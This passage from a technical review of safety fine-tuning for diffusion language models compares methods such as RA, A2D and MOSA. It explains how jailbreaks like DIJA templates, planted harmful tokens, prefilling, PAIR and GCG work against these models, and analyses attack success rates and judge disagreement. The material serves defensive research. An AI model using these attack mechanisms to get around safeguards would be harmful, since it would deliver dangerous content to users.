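The choice of token mattered much less for safety. On each of three attacks, the success rates for the four tokens were within 2.5 points of each other. This suggests that most of the protection comes from training on partly blanked harmful answers, whatever the model has to write in the blanks. A control experiment supports this. Jeung and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary refusals to harmful BeaverTails requests, so the visible words in training always came from a refusal. These models were about as vulnerable as the originals to a test that spreads planted text through the response.

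Jeung and colleagues attribute the better benchmark scores to familiarity. The models already produce long runs of end-of-sequence tokens as padding, so learning to produce more of them disturbs little else, whereas "the" has an ordinary use in nearly every sentence. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why training on "claim" lowered MMLU scores as much as training on "the" did, yet barely lowered MBPP scores. They tried only one word of each kind and give no error ranges for this comparison, so the ranking of the three alternatives may not be reliable.

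The end-of-sequence token is also more practical because software already treats it as the end of the reply. A response filled with "claim" would need special handling before a user saw it.

However, LLaDA Instruct's tendency to use this token, which makes the token a convenient target, also causes the model's GSM8K score to collapse when it generates without blocks. A2D trains the model to use the token even more, and relies on the retained set to limit the added use to harmful text.

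### How long the effect lasts

Jeung and colleagues repeated their divergence measurement on LLaDA 1.5 after A2D training. This time the divergence from the base model stayed large as more of the harmful response became visible, in all three filling orders.

In a simplified case where the response can only end or continue, the divergence at a position is about 4.2 if the trained model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.95 and the base model gives it 0.01.

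A2D trains the model to predict something the base model would hardly ever predict in the middle of an answer, so a large divergence mainly shows that the training worked. The random-order result does rule out that the model learned to stop only near the beginning. But the test requests come from BeaverTails, which also supplied the training examples, so other attacks and other sets of requests are a better test of how widely the effect generalizes.

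### A warning signal during generation

An operator can use the end-of-sequence probability as an alarm because it rises when the text looks harmful. The network already computes this probability at every step, so the alarm doesn't need inserted markers like those Zhang, Estornell and colleagues use.

Jeung and colleagues illustrate two patterns. With an openly harmful request, the probability is high from the first step and the model ends its response immediately. With a harmful request disguised as a story, the probability stays low at first, and the model repeats the opening sentence that the prompt asked for, which announces a harmful answer. The probability then jumps, and the rest of the response consists of end-of-sequence tokens, so the user doesn't get the harmful answer.

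They also tested a simple rule for stopping early. After the first pass through the network, the software checks the end-of-sequence probability at the leftmost blank. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the software stops without generating anything.

The leftmost blank makes sense because end-of-sequence tokens are normal further to the right. Suppose a request is almost certainly harmless, with $h = 0.02$, but 90% of normal answers to it would be over by position 100. The first formula then gives an end-of-sequence probability of $0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.9 \approx 0.90$ at that position, which might cause a false alarm. Hardly any normal answer ends before its first word, so the probability at the leftmost position reflects harmfulness much more directly.

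On LLaDA 1.5, a threshold of 0.9 made the model 6 times faster at refusing the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and wrongly stopped 1.6% of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A threshold of 0.8 made refusals 19.3 times faster but stopped somewhat more of the harmless requests. If these speedups are averages over all 520 requests, and one pass takes almost no time compared with a full response, the rule must have caught about 83% of the harmful requests at 0.9 and about 95% at 0.8. Jeung and colleagues found the same trade-off on HarmBench with all three models.

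The early-stopping rule is narrower than live monitoring. It checks the probability at the first step, when the response is normally blank, so it classifies only the request. To catch a response that turns harmful later, the operator would have to monitor the probability throughout. Jeung and colleagues support this use only with individual examples and don't report how often it would interrupt a harmless answer. The probability also comes from the same network that writes the text, so a request that gets the model to write something harmful may well escape detection too.

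A2D's central idea doesn't require a diffusion model. In a preliminary test, Jeung and colleagues trained two left-to-right models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict an end-of-sequence token after the beginning of harmful text. This stopped all the prefilling attacks in their test. This training resembles that of Qi and colleagues, except that the model ends its response instead of refusing.

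### Refusing templates

*The Devil behind the mask* (Wen, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DIJA, an attack that gives a diffusion model a template instead of an ordinary request. The template alternates fixed text with runs of blanks for the model to fill. The fixed text makes a compliant answer the natural way to fill them, much as planted words do in an anchoring test.

In an appendix, they explore Refusal-Aware Denoising Alignment, a defense against their own attack. They started from about 10,000 harmful instructions, half from the WildGuard dataset and half from a dataset built for circuit breakers, an earlier defense. They turned each instruction into a template and paired it with a standard refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." They fine-tuned LLaDA Instruct to reconstruct the refusal from blanks while the template stayed visible and fixed.

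Wen and colleagues present this as an adaptation of Qi and colleagues' training on harmful openings. The fixed refusal has its own run of blanks, so its words don't have to fit into scattered gaps.

The description is unclear about where the refusal goes. In one passage, it replaces the harmful text expected in the template's blanks. In another, the program appends the refusal to the template and blanks out only the refusal. In the second version, the loss does not train the model on how to handle the template's own blanks, so the model could learn to add a refusal at the end and still fill those blanks with harmful content. The method reduced DIJA's success considerably, though not to zero, so in many cases the model must have learned more than to append a refusal.

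A bigger concern is that the model may learn to refuse harmless templates too. Wen and colleagues say they want it to associate the structure of these templates with a refusal. All their examples are harmful, and they mixed in no ordinary training data, so a model could minimize the loss by refusing every template. But people have good reasons to give a diffusion model text with gaps in it, such as to complete a form letter or write a missing function in the middle of a program. Wen and colleagues checked the model's abilities on standard benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming, which mostly don't contain such tasks and would not reveal the problem.

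Adding harmless templates with their normal completions should help, because the model's response would then have to depend on the content as well. A2D's retained set does this for blanked text in general. Wen and colleagues call their experiment preliminary, and it is better treated as evidence that fine-tuning can weaken this attack than as a finished method.

### MOSA: a refusal in the middle

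Xie and colleagues' MOSA (Middle-tOken Safety Alignment) instead trains the model to place a refusal between the 20th and 60th tokens of the response. They wanted a window late enough that an attacker who controls only the prompt has little influence over it, but early enough to cut off a harmful answer before it gets far.

Each safe sentence, such as "therefore, I cannot answer this question", contains an end-of-sequence token. If an attack gets the model to begin with a compliant phrase, the refusal should still end the response within about 60 tokens. MOSA thus combines a written refusal with the kind of ending A2D uses.

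At each training step, the program takes a harmful question and picks one safe and one harmful sentence at random from two prepared lists. It then tries every place in the window where a sentence $s$ could go and adds up the log-probabilities of its words there. The best place determines the score:

$$\text{score}(s) = \max_{k} \sum_{j=1}^{|s|} \log \pi_\theta(r^{k+j-1} = s_j \mid q, r_0).$$

The reward is the score of the safe sentence minus the score of the harmful one. For example, suppose the safe sentence is "I cannot" and it fits in two places. The model gives the two words probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 at the first place, for a product of 0.02, and 0.4 and 0.5 at the second, for a product of 0.20. The program uses the second place. If the harmful sentence has a probability of 0.05 at its own best place, the reward is $\log(0.20/0.05) \approx 1.39$.

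Taking the maximum lets the model put the refusal wherever it fits best. As in RA, training also includes a KL penalty, here with a weight of 0.05. In Xie and colleagues' run on LLaDA Instruct, the reward rose steeply during the first 500 of 3,000 steps and then settled at about 15 to 18. A reward of 15 means the safe sentence was about 3.3 million times as probable as the harmful one. Part of this ratio may reflect length, though, because the score is a sum over words and a longer sentence tends to score lower regardless of content.

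Xie and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but it is closer to preference training such as DPO, with the preference limited to a stretch of 41 tokens. The published algorithm needs only the model's log-probabilities for prepared sentences. It has little in common with RA's trial and error, because the model doesn't generate practice responses for a reward model to score.

Yamabe and Sakuma point out that MOSA trains from an all-blank response, so the model is never trained on partial responses that already contain compliant words. This is the most important difference from RA and A2D. On Yamabe and Sakuma's anchoring test, MOSA did about as well as RA's blank-start control and far worse than RA itself.

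The filling order makes this limitation more serious. Xie and colleagues found that Dream and MMaDA, like LLaDA, tend to fill blanks from left to right. If an attack produces a compliant opening, many of its words may be in place before the model reaches the 20th position. MOSA has only trained the model on what to write there when everything else is blank. The method works best if the model writes the refusal early, before the opening can override it.

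Xie and colleagues report some evidence of this. Under attack, the model sometimes began with a compliant phrase, and a refusal appeared mid-response within a few steps. The rest of the response was an odd, incoherent attempt to connect the two, and the attack failed. This counts as a success for safety, but the user receives a muddled reply instead of a clear refusal.

Xie and colleagues also trained a control in the same way, but applied the reward to the first tokens instead of the middle ones. MOSA resisted all eight of their prompt-based attacks better than this control. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a refusal planted at the start of a base model's response prevented more harm than one planted further in. The difference may arise because LLaDA Instruct had already learned to refuse at the start during its original safety training. More training there would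 then add little, whereas training it to refuse in the middle would give it another chance to stop a harmful response. Nobody seems to have tested this by applying MOSA and its control to a model without earlier safety training.

The training questions probably contributed as well. All 3,000 came from SORRY-Bench, which includes requests rewritten with 20 common jailbreak methods. Xie and colleagues credit this data for much of the control's improvement. MOSA did less well against requests hidden in elaborate stories, and they suggest that the training questions included too few of these.

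### The four methods side by side

RA, A2D and Refusal-Aware Denoising Alignment train the model with text that favors compliance already in its context, while MOSA does not. Several newer methods from 2026 correct the response during decoding without changing the model's weights. They include the method of Wang and colleagues, *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* and *The Tokens Strike Back*.

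| | RA | A2D | Refusal-Aware Denoising Alignment | MOSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Harmful answer with most tokens blanked; more stay visible as training goes on | Harmful answer with a random share of tokens blanked | Template of fixed text and blanks | All blanks |
| Target | No fixed text; any response that the reward model scores highly | End-of-sequence token in every blank | A standard refusal | A refusal sentence between tokens 20 and 60 |
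| Learning signal | Reward for the finished response, through GRPO | Prediction loss on the blanks | Prediction loss on the refusal | Log-probability of a safe sentence minus that of a harmful one, with a KL penalty |
| Data | About 30,000 BeaverTails pairs | 3,021 BeaverTails pairs according to the appendix, 30,000 according to the main text | About 10,000 templates with refusals | 3,000 SORRY-Bench questions |
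| Safe output | Worded response built around the harmful tokens | Silence, after any words already committed | Worded refusal, much the same each time | Worded refusal that ends the response early |

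## How recovery is tested and scored

The four methods train models to end their responses differently, from a worded response to silence, so a test can't look for only one safe response. It needs a set of harmful requests, a way of pushing the model toward compliance, fixed decoding settings, and a judge that labels each finished response harmful or harmless. Changing any of these can greatly change the attack success rate.

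### What the tester has to control

| Test | Access it assumes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Changing the response during denoising | Leaves a random selection of words from a harmful response in place at a chosen step |
| PAD | Changing the response during denoising | Fixes short connecting phrases at set positions and leaves the rest blank |
| DIJA | Supplying a partly blank text | Surrounds the blanks with fixed text that suits a compliant answer |
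| FITS (fill in the sentence) | Supplying a partly blank text | Blanks out one sentence of an otherwise complete harmful response |
| GCG variants | Computing gradients from the model's weights | Optimize a string of characters to append to the request |
| PAIR | Sending prompts and reading replies | Has a second language model revise the request after each reply |
| ReNeLLM | Sending prompts and reading replies | Rewrites the request and embeds it in another task |
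| Crescendo | Sending prompts and reading replies | Approaches the request gradually over several turns of conversation |

Anyone who runs an open model can apply all of these tests. Wen and colleagues point out that DIJA works on a closed model only if the provider lets users edit or fill in the model's side of the conversation. A provider can block DIJA by not letting users place blanks freely, but the researchers expect many providers to offer this kind of editing because filling gaps is one of the main advantages of diffusion models.

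An attacker needs the model's weights to find a GCG string but can then use it in an ordinary prompt. Against LLaDA Instruct, the version that Yamabe and Sakuma adapted to diffusion models succeeded 58.0% of the time and took 0.2 hours per request. The version that relies on noisy probability estimates succeeded 20.0% of the time and took 4.3 hours per request.

Anchoring, PAD, DIJA and FITS measure recovery directly because the model starts with compliant or harmful text already in place. The prompt-based tests start from a blank response, so a model can pass them by refusing immediately, without recovering from anything.

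Anchoring is the easiest of these tests to interpret because the intervention step alone controls how much harmful text the model must recover from. Yamabe and Sakuma argue that PAD and DIJA are less suitable for measurement because their strength depends on hand-picked words and positions. But a real attacker would also pick the words and positions that work best, so choosing them at random may understate the danger from a given number of tokens.

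### The requests

| Request set | Size | Use in these papers |
|---|---|---|
| JBB-Behaviors, from JailbreakBench | 100 | Usually all 100 |
| AdvBench | 520 | 50 in the RA tests |
| HarmBench | 400 | All 400, or the first 160 in the main A2D tests |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | All 313 |

The choice of set affects the measured rate of harmful responses even without an attack. Wang and colleagues gave LLaDA Instruct plain requests from three of these sets, and Llama Guard 3 classified 1.0% of the responses as harmful on JBB-Behaviors, 1.3% on StrongREJECT and 28.8% on HarmBench. The difference between sets probably explains much of the gap between the 2.0% that Yamabe and Sakuma measured for this model on JBB-Behaviors and the 14.6% that Jeung and colleagues measured on HarmBench.

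Yamabe and Sakuma describe AdvBench as easier to refuse than JBB-Behaviors because its requests are more direct. That fits their results when only one harmful token was present. But at step 4, LLaDA Instruct's attack success rate was 54% on AdvBench and 44% on JBB-Behaviors. The AdvBench figure comes from only 50 requests, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

StrongREJECT includes a judge, a fine-tuned model that rates how harmful a response is without relying on whether it contains a refusal. Its scores can differ considerably from the results of checking for refusal phrases. When Wen and colleagues applied DIJA to Dream, 96.6% of the responses contained no refusal phrase, but the average StrongREJECT score was only 49.8 out of 100.

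### Three judges

Yamabe and Sakuma scored their tests in three ways:

- **GPT-4o** reads the request and the response and gives a score from 1 to 5. A 1 is a refusal, and a 2 is a warning or some general information. A 3 engages with the request without precautions, though the content isn't glaringly inappropriate. A 4 contains clearly prohibited content, and a 5 fulfills the request completely. Scores of 3 or more count as harmful.
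- **Llama Guard 3** reads the same text and labels it harmful or harmless.
- **Phrase matching** searches the response for 41 phrases that are common in refusals. If it finds none of them, the response counts as harmful.

The cutoff on the first scale is a matter of choice. Wen and colleagues use nearly the same scale but treat only a 5 as a successful attack, so a response that scores 3 or 4 counts as a failure in the other paper but not in theirs.

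The three judges can disagree widely, as these attack success rates (in percent, on JBB-Behaviors) show:

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama Guard 3 | Phrase matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA Instruct, anchoring at step 32 | 96.7 | 92.0 | 72.7 |
| LLaDA Instruct after RA, anchoring at step 32 | 50.7 | 28.3 | 14.3 |
| LLaDA Instruct, PAIR | 44.3 | 5.0 | 41.7 |

At step 32, RA reduced the rate by 48% according to GPT-4o, 69% according to Llama Guard 3 and 80% according to phrase matching. The three judges also disagreed on AdvBench, where they gave the RA-trained model 60%, 38% and 4%, respectively.

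The results of the phrase check and GPT-4o's ratings probably differ because a response can be part refusal and part harmful answer when so many harmful tokens are already in place at step 32. Only 14.3% of the RA-trained model's responses contained none of the 41 phrases, but GPT-4o rated 50.7% harmful. So at least 36.4% of all responses, or about 72% of those rated harmful, contained at least one of the phrases and were still rated harmful.

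Phrase matching handles such mixed text badly because a single listed phrase anywhere makes the whole response count as safe. The list includes "However", "In fact", "crime" and "responsible", which can easily appear in a harmful answer. Suppose again that opening a certain blue box counts as harmful. "Turn the key. In fact, the lid then lifts by itself" would count as safe. "No, I won't explain that" would count as harmful, and so would an empty response, so this method can't score A2D sensibly.

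Lists also differ between papers. Wen and colleagues use a list of 28 phrases that leaves out "However" and "In fact", so it will tend to give higher attack success rates for the same responses.

Llama Guard 3 is the outlier with PAIR. Yamabe and Sakuma read some of the responses and found that PAIR's revisions often soften a request until the answer is no longer harmful. Phrase matching still counts such an answer as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. GPT-4o's high figure is harder to explain, but the researchers told it that the model should not comply with any of the requests, which may have led it to penalize answers to requests that had become harmless.

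The finished response includes the planted words, so a judge that reads all of it may label it harmful because of text the tester wrote. This matters little with one planted token, but much more with 32. In FITS, nearly the whole response is planted, so a fair score has to cover only the sentence the model filled in.

### Checking judges against people

Wen and colleagues had two people score 100 responses to DIJA, 25 from each of four models, on GPT-4o's scale. With a cutoff of 3, GPT-4o agreed with them on 94% and 93% of the responses, and they agreed with each other on 96%. Wen and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

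$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. They give values of 0.88 and 0.86 for GPT-4o, which imply a chance agreement of about 50%.

That is odd, because it would require roughly half the responses to be safe. If half of them scored 2 or less, the average score could not exceed 3.5, yet these models averaged 3.9 or more under DIJA on every request set. Either the sample was unusual or the calculation assumed 50%. If 85% of the responses were harmful, 94% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.76, which is still good but lower than the published figure.

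Wang and colleagues made a similar check on Llama Guard 3. On one set of LLaDA responses to DIJA, it classified 8% as harmful, compared with 13% for a second classifier, Beaver-Dam-7B, and 14% and 12% for two human annotators. The annotators marked a response unsafe even if it began with a refusal and turned harmful later. Llama Guard 3 may miss some of these cases, but a gap of four to six responses is weak evidence.

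Both checks used models without recovery training, so they don't show which judge is right about the RA-trained model at step 32, where the judges disagree most. People would have to read those responses to find out.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge would leave some uncertainty, because the test sets are small. If the true attack success rate is $p$ and a test uses $n$ independent requests, the standard error is

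$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a test finds harmful responses to 10% of 100 requests, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 100} = 0.03$, or 3 percentage points. The measured 10% is compatible with true rates from about 6% to 17%. The standard error rises to 4.2 points with 50 requests and falls to 2.4 points with 160. A test can also find no harmful responses when the true rate is above zero. If the true rate were 3%, this would happen in about 5% of tests with 100 requests.

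Yamabe and Sakuma report the standard deviation over three runs, which measures something else. All the runs use the same 100 requests, so the spread reflects randomness in the attack, the masking and the decoding, but not the choice of requests. If request $i$ leads to a harmful response with probability $p_i$, and these probabilities average $p$, the squared standard error splits into two parts:

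$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\,\text{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big] + \frac{1}{n}\,\text{Var}(p_i).$$

Repeated runs on the same requests measure how much the success rate varies between runs, but not how much it depends on which requests were chosen. Suppose ten of 100 requests always succeed and the other ninety never do. Every run then gives exactly 10%, so the standard deviation across runs is zero, but the standard error is still 3 points because a different set of 100 requests might have contained seven or thirteen that succeed. Something similar happened with DIJA, which succeeded 92.0% of the time against LLaDA Instruct with a standard deviation of 0.0 but a standard error of 2.7 points.

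A comparison between two models can be more precise when both are tested on the same requests. Suppose one model fails on ten of 100 requests, and another fails on those ten and five more. The standard error of the five-point difference is about 2.2 points, compared with 4.7 if the models had been tested on separate sets of 100. Calculating the smaller figure requires each model's result on each request, but the papers' tables give only totals.

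### Length, filling order and the source of the planted text

Yamabe and Sakuma repeated the anchoring test with generation lengths from 32 to 512. For the original models, length made little difference to most of the curve, but at 512 the attack success rate rose even without an intervention. They suggest that a model treats many blanks as a request for a long answer, and refusals are usually short. Wen and colleagues give an example in which LLaDA 1.5 refuses a sensitive question when the response length is short but answers it when the length is longer.

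After RA, the share of the response that is already harmful matters more. At one token per step, 16 steps fill half of a 32-position response but only 3% of a 512-position one, so the intervention step means little unless the paper also gives the response length.

The effect of response length also depends on how a model was trained. Jeung and colleagues tested LLaDA 1.5 with PAIR and found that longer responses made the original model less safe. A version fine-tuned on refusals was least safe at 256 positions, while a version fine-tuned on safe answers was less safe at 64 than at 128 or 256. They used 512 positions in their main tests because that length was consistently difficult. Yamabe and Sakuma used 128, which may partly explain why PAIR succeeded much less often against LLaDA Instruct in their tests. The number of attempts doesn't explain the gap, since Yamabe and Sakuma allowed PAIR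 up to 25 per request and Jeung and colleagues allowed up to 15.

Jeung and colleagues also compared five orders in which a model can fill its blanks. Across these orders, the DIJA attack's success rate against the original LLaDA Instruct ranged only from 76.9% to 84.4%. For Dream, switching from left-to-right to right-to-left filling reduced the success rate of the PAIR attack from 19.4% to 0.6% and that of the ReNeLLM attack from 49.4% to zero. These lower rates did not mean Dream was safer. In the reverse order it mostly produced end-of-sequence tokens, probably because its developers built it from a left-to-right model. A tester can detect this problem by checking whether the model still answers harmless questions with the same settings.

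JBB-Behaviors and AdvBench supply only the opening of each harmful response, so Yamabe and Sakuma used Llama 3.1 8B to write the rest of the planted text, and people reviewed the results. A diffusion model might continue its own wording more easily than a left-to-right model's, so planting text it wrote itself would make the attack stronger, but they did not compare sources.

The source of the template seems to matter little to DIJA's success rate. With LLaDA Instruct on HarmBench, Wen and colleagues measured a rate of 55.5% when Qwen2.5 7B wrote the templates, 60.0% when GPT-4o did, and 54.8% when every request used the same simple connecting text.

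### The same test at 83% and 8%

One disagreement is too large for any of these explanations to account for. Yamabe and Sakuma applied DIJA to the original LLaDA Instruct with the 100 JailbreakBench requests, and Llama Guard 3 rated 83.0% of the responses harmful. Wang and colleagues used the same attack, model, requests and judge, but reported 8.0%.

The gap is about 16 times its standard error, so chance is not a realistic explanation. The judge is not a realistic explanation either, because the two people who read Wang and colleagues' model responses also found few harmful ones. Other work gives more support to the higher figure. Wen and colleagues measured 81.0% with a different judge, and Jeung and colleagues measured 87.5%.

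A possible cause is that Wang and colleagues put the template in the prompt. DIJA is meant to put its fixed text and blanks in the response, but the decoding procedure they describe starts with a prompt followed by an all-blank response. If the template was in the prompt, the model could have written an ordinary refusal after it. They report that 95% of LLaDA's responses in this test began with a standard refusal, which would be surprising if the template's text already occupied the response.

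An experiment by Wen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On HarmBench, DIJA's success rate fell from 55.5% to 14.0% when they removed the blanks, and to 16.8% when they removed the text between them. Without its mixture of text and blanks, the attack did no better than plain requests, which succeeded 17.7% of the time.

But a misplaced template would not explain the other differences between the two studies. ReNeLLM, which uses no blanks, succeeded against LLaDA Instruct 0.33% of the time in Wang and colleagues' tests and 77.3% of the time in Yamabe and Sakuma's, again with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. PAIR instead succeeded more often in Wang and colleagues' tests, at 48% compared with 5.0%. These tests may have used different requests or search procedures.

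The cause of the DIJA gap is therefore still unconfirmed. Running the same templates once in the prompt and once in the response would show whether their position explains the gap. Until that test is run, the 8% is a poor baseline for judging a defense against DIJA, because the attack may never have put the model in the state that recovery training is meant to handle.

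## How well recovery-trained models resist attacks

The best evidence for recovery training comes from comparing two copies of the same model. Yamabe and Sakuma trained one with RA. For the other, the control, they fixed the intervention step at 0, so every practice response started from blanks. Both copies used the same data, reward model, algorithm and number of updates, so if the RA copy resists an attack better, the contaminated starts must be the reason.

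The other comparisons are harder to interpret. The supervised fine-tuning, DPO and MOSA baselines were trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of paired responses with safety labels, while RA used BeaverTails. RA could therefore outperform these baselines partly because of its data or its reward model.

### Harmful words scattered through the response

The table gives attack success rates in percent for the anchoring test on JBB-Behaviors, with GPT-4o as the judge. Each step corresponds to about one harmful word.

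| | No attack | Step 1 | Step 4 | Step 8 | Step 16 | Step 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, control | 1.7 | 7.3 | 22.0 | 49.0 | 76.7 | 92.3 |
| LLaDA, RA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 50.7 |
| LLaDA 1.5, control | 1.0 | 7.0 | 27.7 | 51.3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5, RA | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 43.0 |
| MMaDA, control | 2.0 | 6.3 | 25.3 | 49.3 | 80.7 | 94.7 |
| MMaDA, RA | 3.3 | 6.3 | 13.0 | 15.7 | 34.3 | 79.3 |

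Training from blank responses gives some protection, but the benefit fades quickly as harmful words accumulate. On LLaDA, the attack success rate at step 4 was 44.0% for the original model and 22.0% for the control, which was trained this way. At step 16, the rates were 88.7% for the original, 76.7% for the control and 8.3% for RA.

The RA version of LLaDA withstood more harmful words than the control. With about 32 in place, it gave harmful responses roughly as often as the control did with about eight, and with about 16, roughly as often as the control did with one.

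The RA model had a lower rate of harmful responses than the control under all three judging methods. At step 16 on LLaDA, Llama Guard 3 rated 63.7% of the control's responses harmful and 2.0% of the RA model's. Phrase matching gave 35.3% for the control and 6.7% for the RA model. On the 50 AdvBench requests, GPT-4o's figures were 86% and 6%.

Learning to refuse from a blank response seems to give the same limited protection whether or not the model could refuse beforehand. The original LLaDA already refused nearly every plain request, so its control's practice responses were mostly refusals, and GRPO had few failures to correct. The original MMaDA answered 79.7% of plain requests harmfully, so its control had many failures to learn from, and training cut that rate to 2.0%. Yet the two controls ended up within about four points of each other at every intervention step, which is evidence against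 the idea that the LLaDA control's protection was limited because it had little to learn.

RA's protection weakens sharply between steps 16 and 32. Yamabe and Sakuma argue that it is practically impossible to write a safe response that fits so many harmful words already in place. That is probably part of the reason, but the training range may matter too. The default range is unknown, so step 32 may be at or beyond its end.

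RA helped MMaDA less than the LLaDA models. At step 1, the RA version did no better than the control, and at step 16 it gave harmful responses to 34.3% of the requests. MMaDA had to learn both to refuse and to recover within the same 2,500 updates, while the schedule made the starting states steadily harder. Longer training, or a first round of ordinary refusal training, might close the gap, but Yamabe and Sakuma don't report trying either.

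MOSA performed much like the control. On LLaDA, its attack success rates were 24.0% at step 4, 79.7% at step 16 and 94.7% at step 32. However, Yamabe and Sakuma trained it on the preferred and rejected responses in PKU-SafeRLHF, whereas Xie and colleagues, who published the method, used prepared refusal sentences and questions that included many disguised requests. The original data might have helped against disguised requests. It would probably matter less in the anchoring test, because neither version trains the model on responses that already contain compliant words.

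### Connecting phrases and templates

RA's training did not include PAD's connecting phrases or DIJA's templates. The model instead practiced recovering from states that contained random words from harmful answers, so these tests show whether its ability to recover generalizes to attacks it wasn't trained on.

| | PAD, original | PAD, control | PAD, RA | DIJA, original | DIJA, control | DIJA, RA |
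|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 67.3 | 40.7 | 1.0 | 92.0 | 82.3 | 35.7 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 61.7 | 49.3 | 1.0 | 89.7 | 81.7 | 36.0 |
| MMaDA | 99.3 | 35.7 | 24.3 | 97.3 | 88.0 | 70.0 |

These are again percentages on JBB-Behaviors, judged by GPT-4o. With RA, PAD almost never succeeds on the two LLaDA models, but DIJA still succeeds about a third of the time.

The anchoring results help explain the difference. In all three controls, PAD's success rate falls between the rates for steps 4 and 8, so it is about as strong as four to eight random harmful words. DIJA's success rate falls between the rates for steps 16 and 32, both for the controls and for the RA models. RA therefore seems to protect against DIJA about as well as against a similarly strong attack using scattered words. If the models had only learned to handle randomly scattered words, DIJA's coherent text should have succeeded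 more often than the anchoring results predict.

DIJA's remaining success rate on LLaDA also depends on the judge. Llama Guard 3 rated 11.7% of the RA model's responses harmful, a third of GPT-4o's figure. It rated 71.3% of the control's responses harmful, so RA's advantage remains large. On AdvBench, GPT-4o rated 88% of the control's responses harmful and 18% of the RA model's.

### A2D on partly written answers

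Jeung and colleagues tested A2D, which teaches the model to end its response at any blank in a harmful answer, on HarmBench requests with 512 positions for each response. They compared it with three other fine-tuning methods: ordinary refusal training, supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, and VRPO, the preference-training method Zhu and colleagues used to build LLaDA 1.5. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. "Opening" means prefilling.

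| | Original | Refusal training | Safe answers | VRPO | A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, opening | 69.6 | 65.8 | 56.9 | 9.0 | 1.9 |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 82.9 | 79.6 | 78.8 | 45.0 | 1.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5, opening | 67.7 | 66.0 | 60.4 | 57.3 | 3.8 |
| LLaDA 1.5, DIJA | 82.7 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 72.5 | 3.5 |
| Dream, opening | 64.0 | 34.4 | 63.1 | 12.7 | 0.0 |
| Dream, DIJA | 84.4 | 85.4 | 89.4 | 68.1 | 0.0 |

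Neither refusal training nor fine-tuning on safe answers gave any of the models much protection against DIJA. Like the experiment with other target tokens, this suggests that A2D's protection comes mainly from the harmful words visible during training. These comparisons are less strict controls than the one for RA, though, because their targets also differ from A2D's.

VRPO's results are harder to interpret. It helped a good deal on LLaDA but much less on LLaDA 1.5. On Dream, it helped far more against openings than against DIJA. It may help because preference training on a diffusion model also blanks out parts of the rejected answer, so the model sees some harmful words and learns to make the missing ones less probable. This covers some of the same states as recovery training, but it doesn't teach the model a safe way to finish. A second round of VRPO may have added little on LLaDA 1.5 because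 that model had already been through one.

A2D also protected models against DIJA on three other sets of requests: StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and AdvBench. DIJA succeeded at most 1.3% of the time against any of the three A2D models, compared with 77–92% before A2D training.

Models trained with A2D also resist attacks when they fill their blanks in a different order. Jeung and colleagues tried left to right, right to left, most confident first, lowest entropy first and random. Across these orders, DIJA's success rate was 0.6% to 1.3% on LLaDA, 1.9% to 3.8% on LLaDA 1.5, and zero on Dream. A2D's training masks random positions, so no order should produce a state entirely unfamiliar to the model.

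The hardest test used on A2D is FITS, in which the tester supplies a harmful answer with one sentence missing. A2D reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero on LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 and to zero on Dream, where the rate stayed above 60% with every other method.

Yamabe and Sakuma found that a model could hardly write a fitting safe response once harmful words filled a quarter of the positions. In FITS, harmful words fill nearly all the positions, but an A2D model only has to leave the gap empty. So RA's difficulty at step 32 may come partly from having to write a response, and not only from the amount of harmful text.

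### Training on refused templates

Wen and colleagues trained LLaDA to answer DIJA templates with a fixed refusal. DIJA's success rate fell from 81.0% to 25.0% on JailbreakBench and from 55.5% to 32.5% on HarmBench. The average StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 100, fell from 60.8 to 29.4.

These reductions are modest for a model trained on about 10,000 templates from the same pipeline that produced the test templates. RA and A2D were not trained on DIJA templates. The test used different requests from those in training but the same type of attack, and Wen and colleagues did not report how the trained model handles anchoring or attacks through the prompt.

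Some of the model's responses also appear to both refuse and comply. On JailbreakBench, only 19.0% contained no refusal phrase, but the judge rated 25.0% harmful, so at least 6% contained both a refusal phrase and harmful content. On HarmBench, the share of responses without a refusal phrase fell by 62.5 points, but the share rated harmful fell by only 23.0 points. Many of the new refusals must have replaced answers that the judge already considered harmless, or appeared next to harmful text.

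One would expect this if training had partly taught the model just to append a refusal. The method is not described clearly enough to rule that out, but reading the responses that contain both harmful text and a refusal would help settle the question.

### Attacks through the prompt

PAIR, ReNeLLM, Crescendo and GCG leave the response blank at the start. RA's training is for recovering after harmful text has appeared in the response, so it is less obvious that it should help against these attacks. The table gives attack success rates in percent on JBB-Behaviors, as judged by GPT-4o. The GCG column uses the version adapted to diffusion models.

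| | PAIR | ReNeLLM | Crescendo | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, original | 44.3 | 92.7 | 81.3 | 58.0 |
| LLaDA, control | 26.3 | 75.7 | 71.3 | 25.0 |
| LLaDA, RA | 10.0 | 72.3 | 45.0 | 11.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5, original | 45.3 | 96.7 | 81.7 | 49.5 |
| LLaDA 1.5, control | 38.7 | 79.3 | 68.5 | 27.7 |
| LLaDA 1.5, RA | 16.0 | 71.7 | 47.0 | 15.0 |
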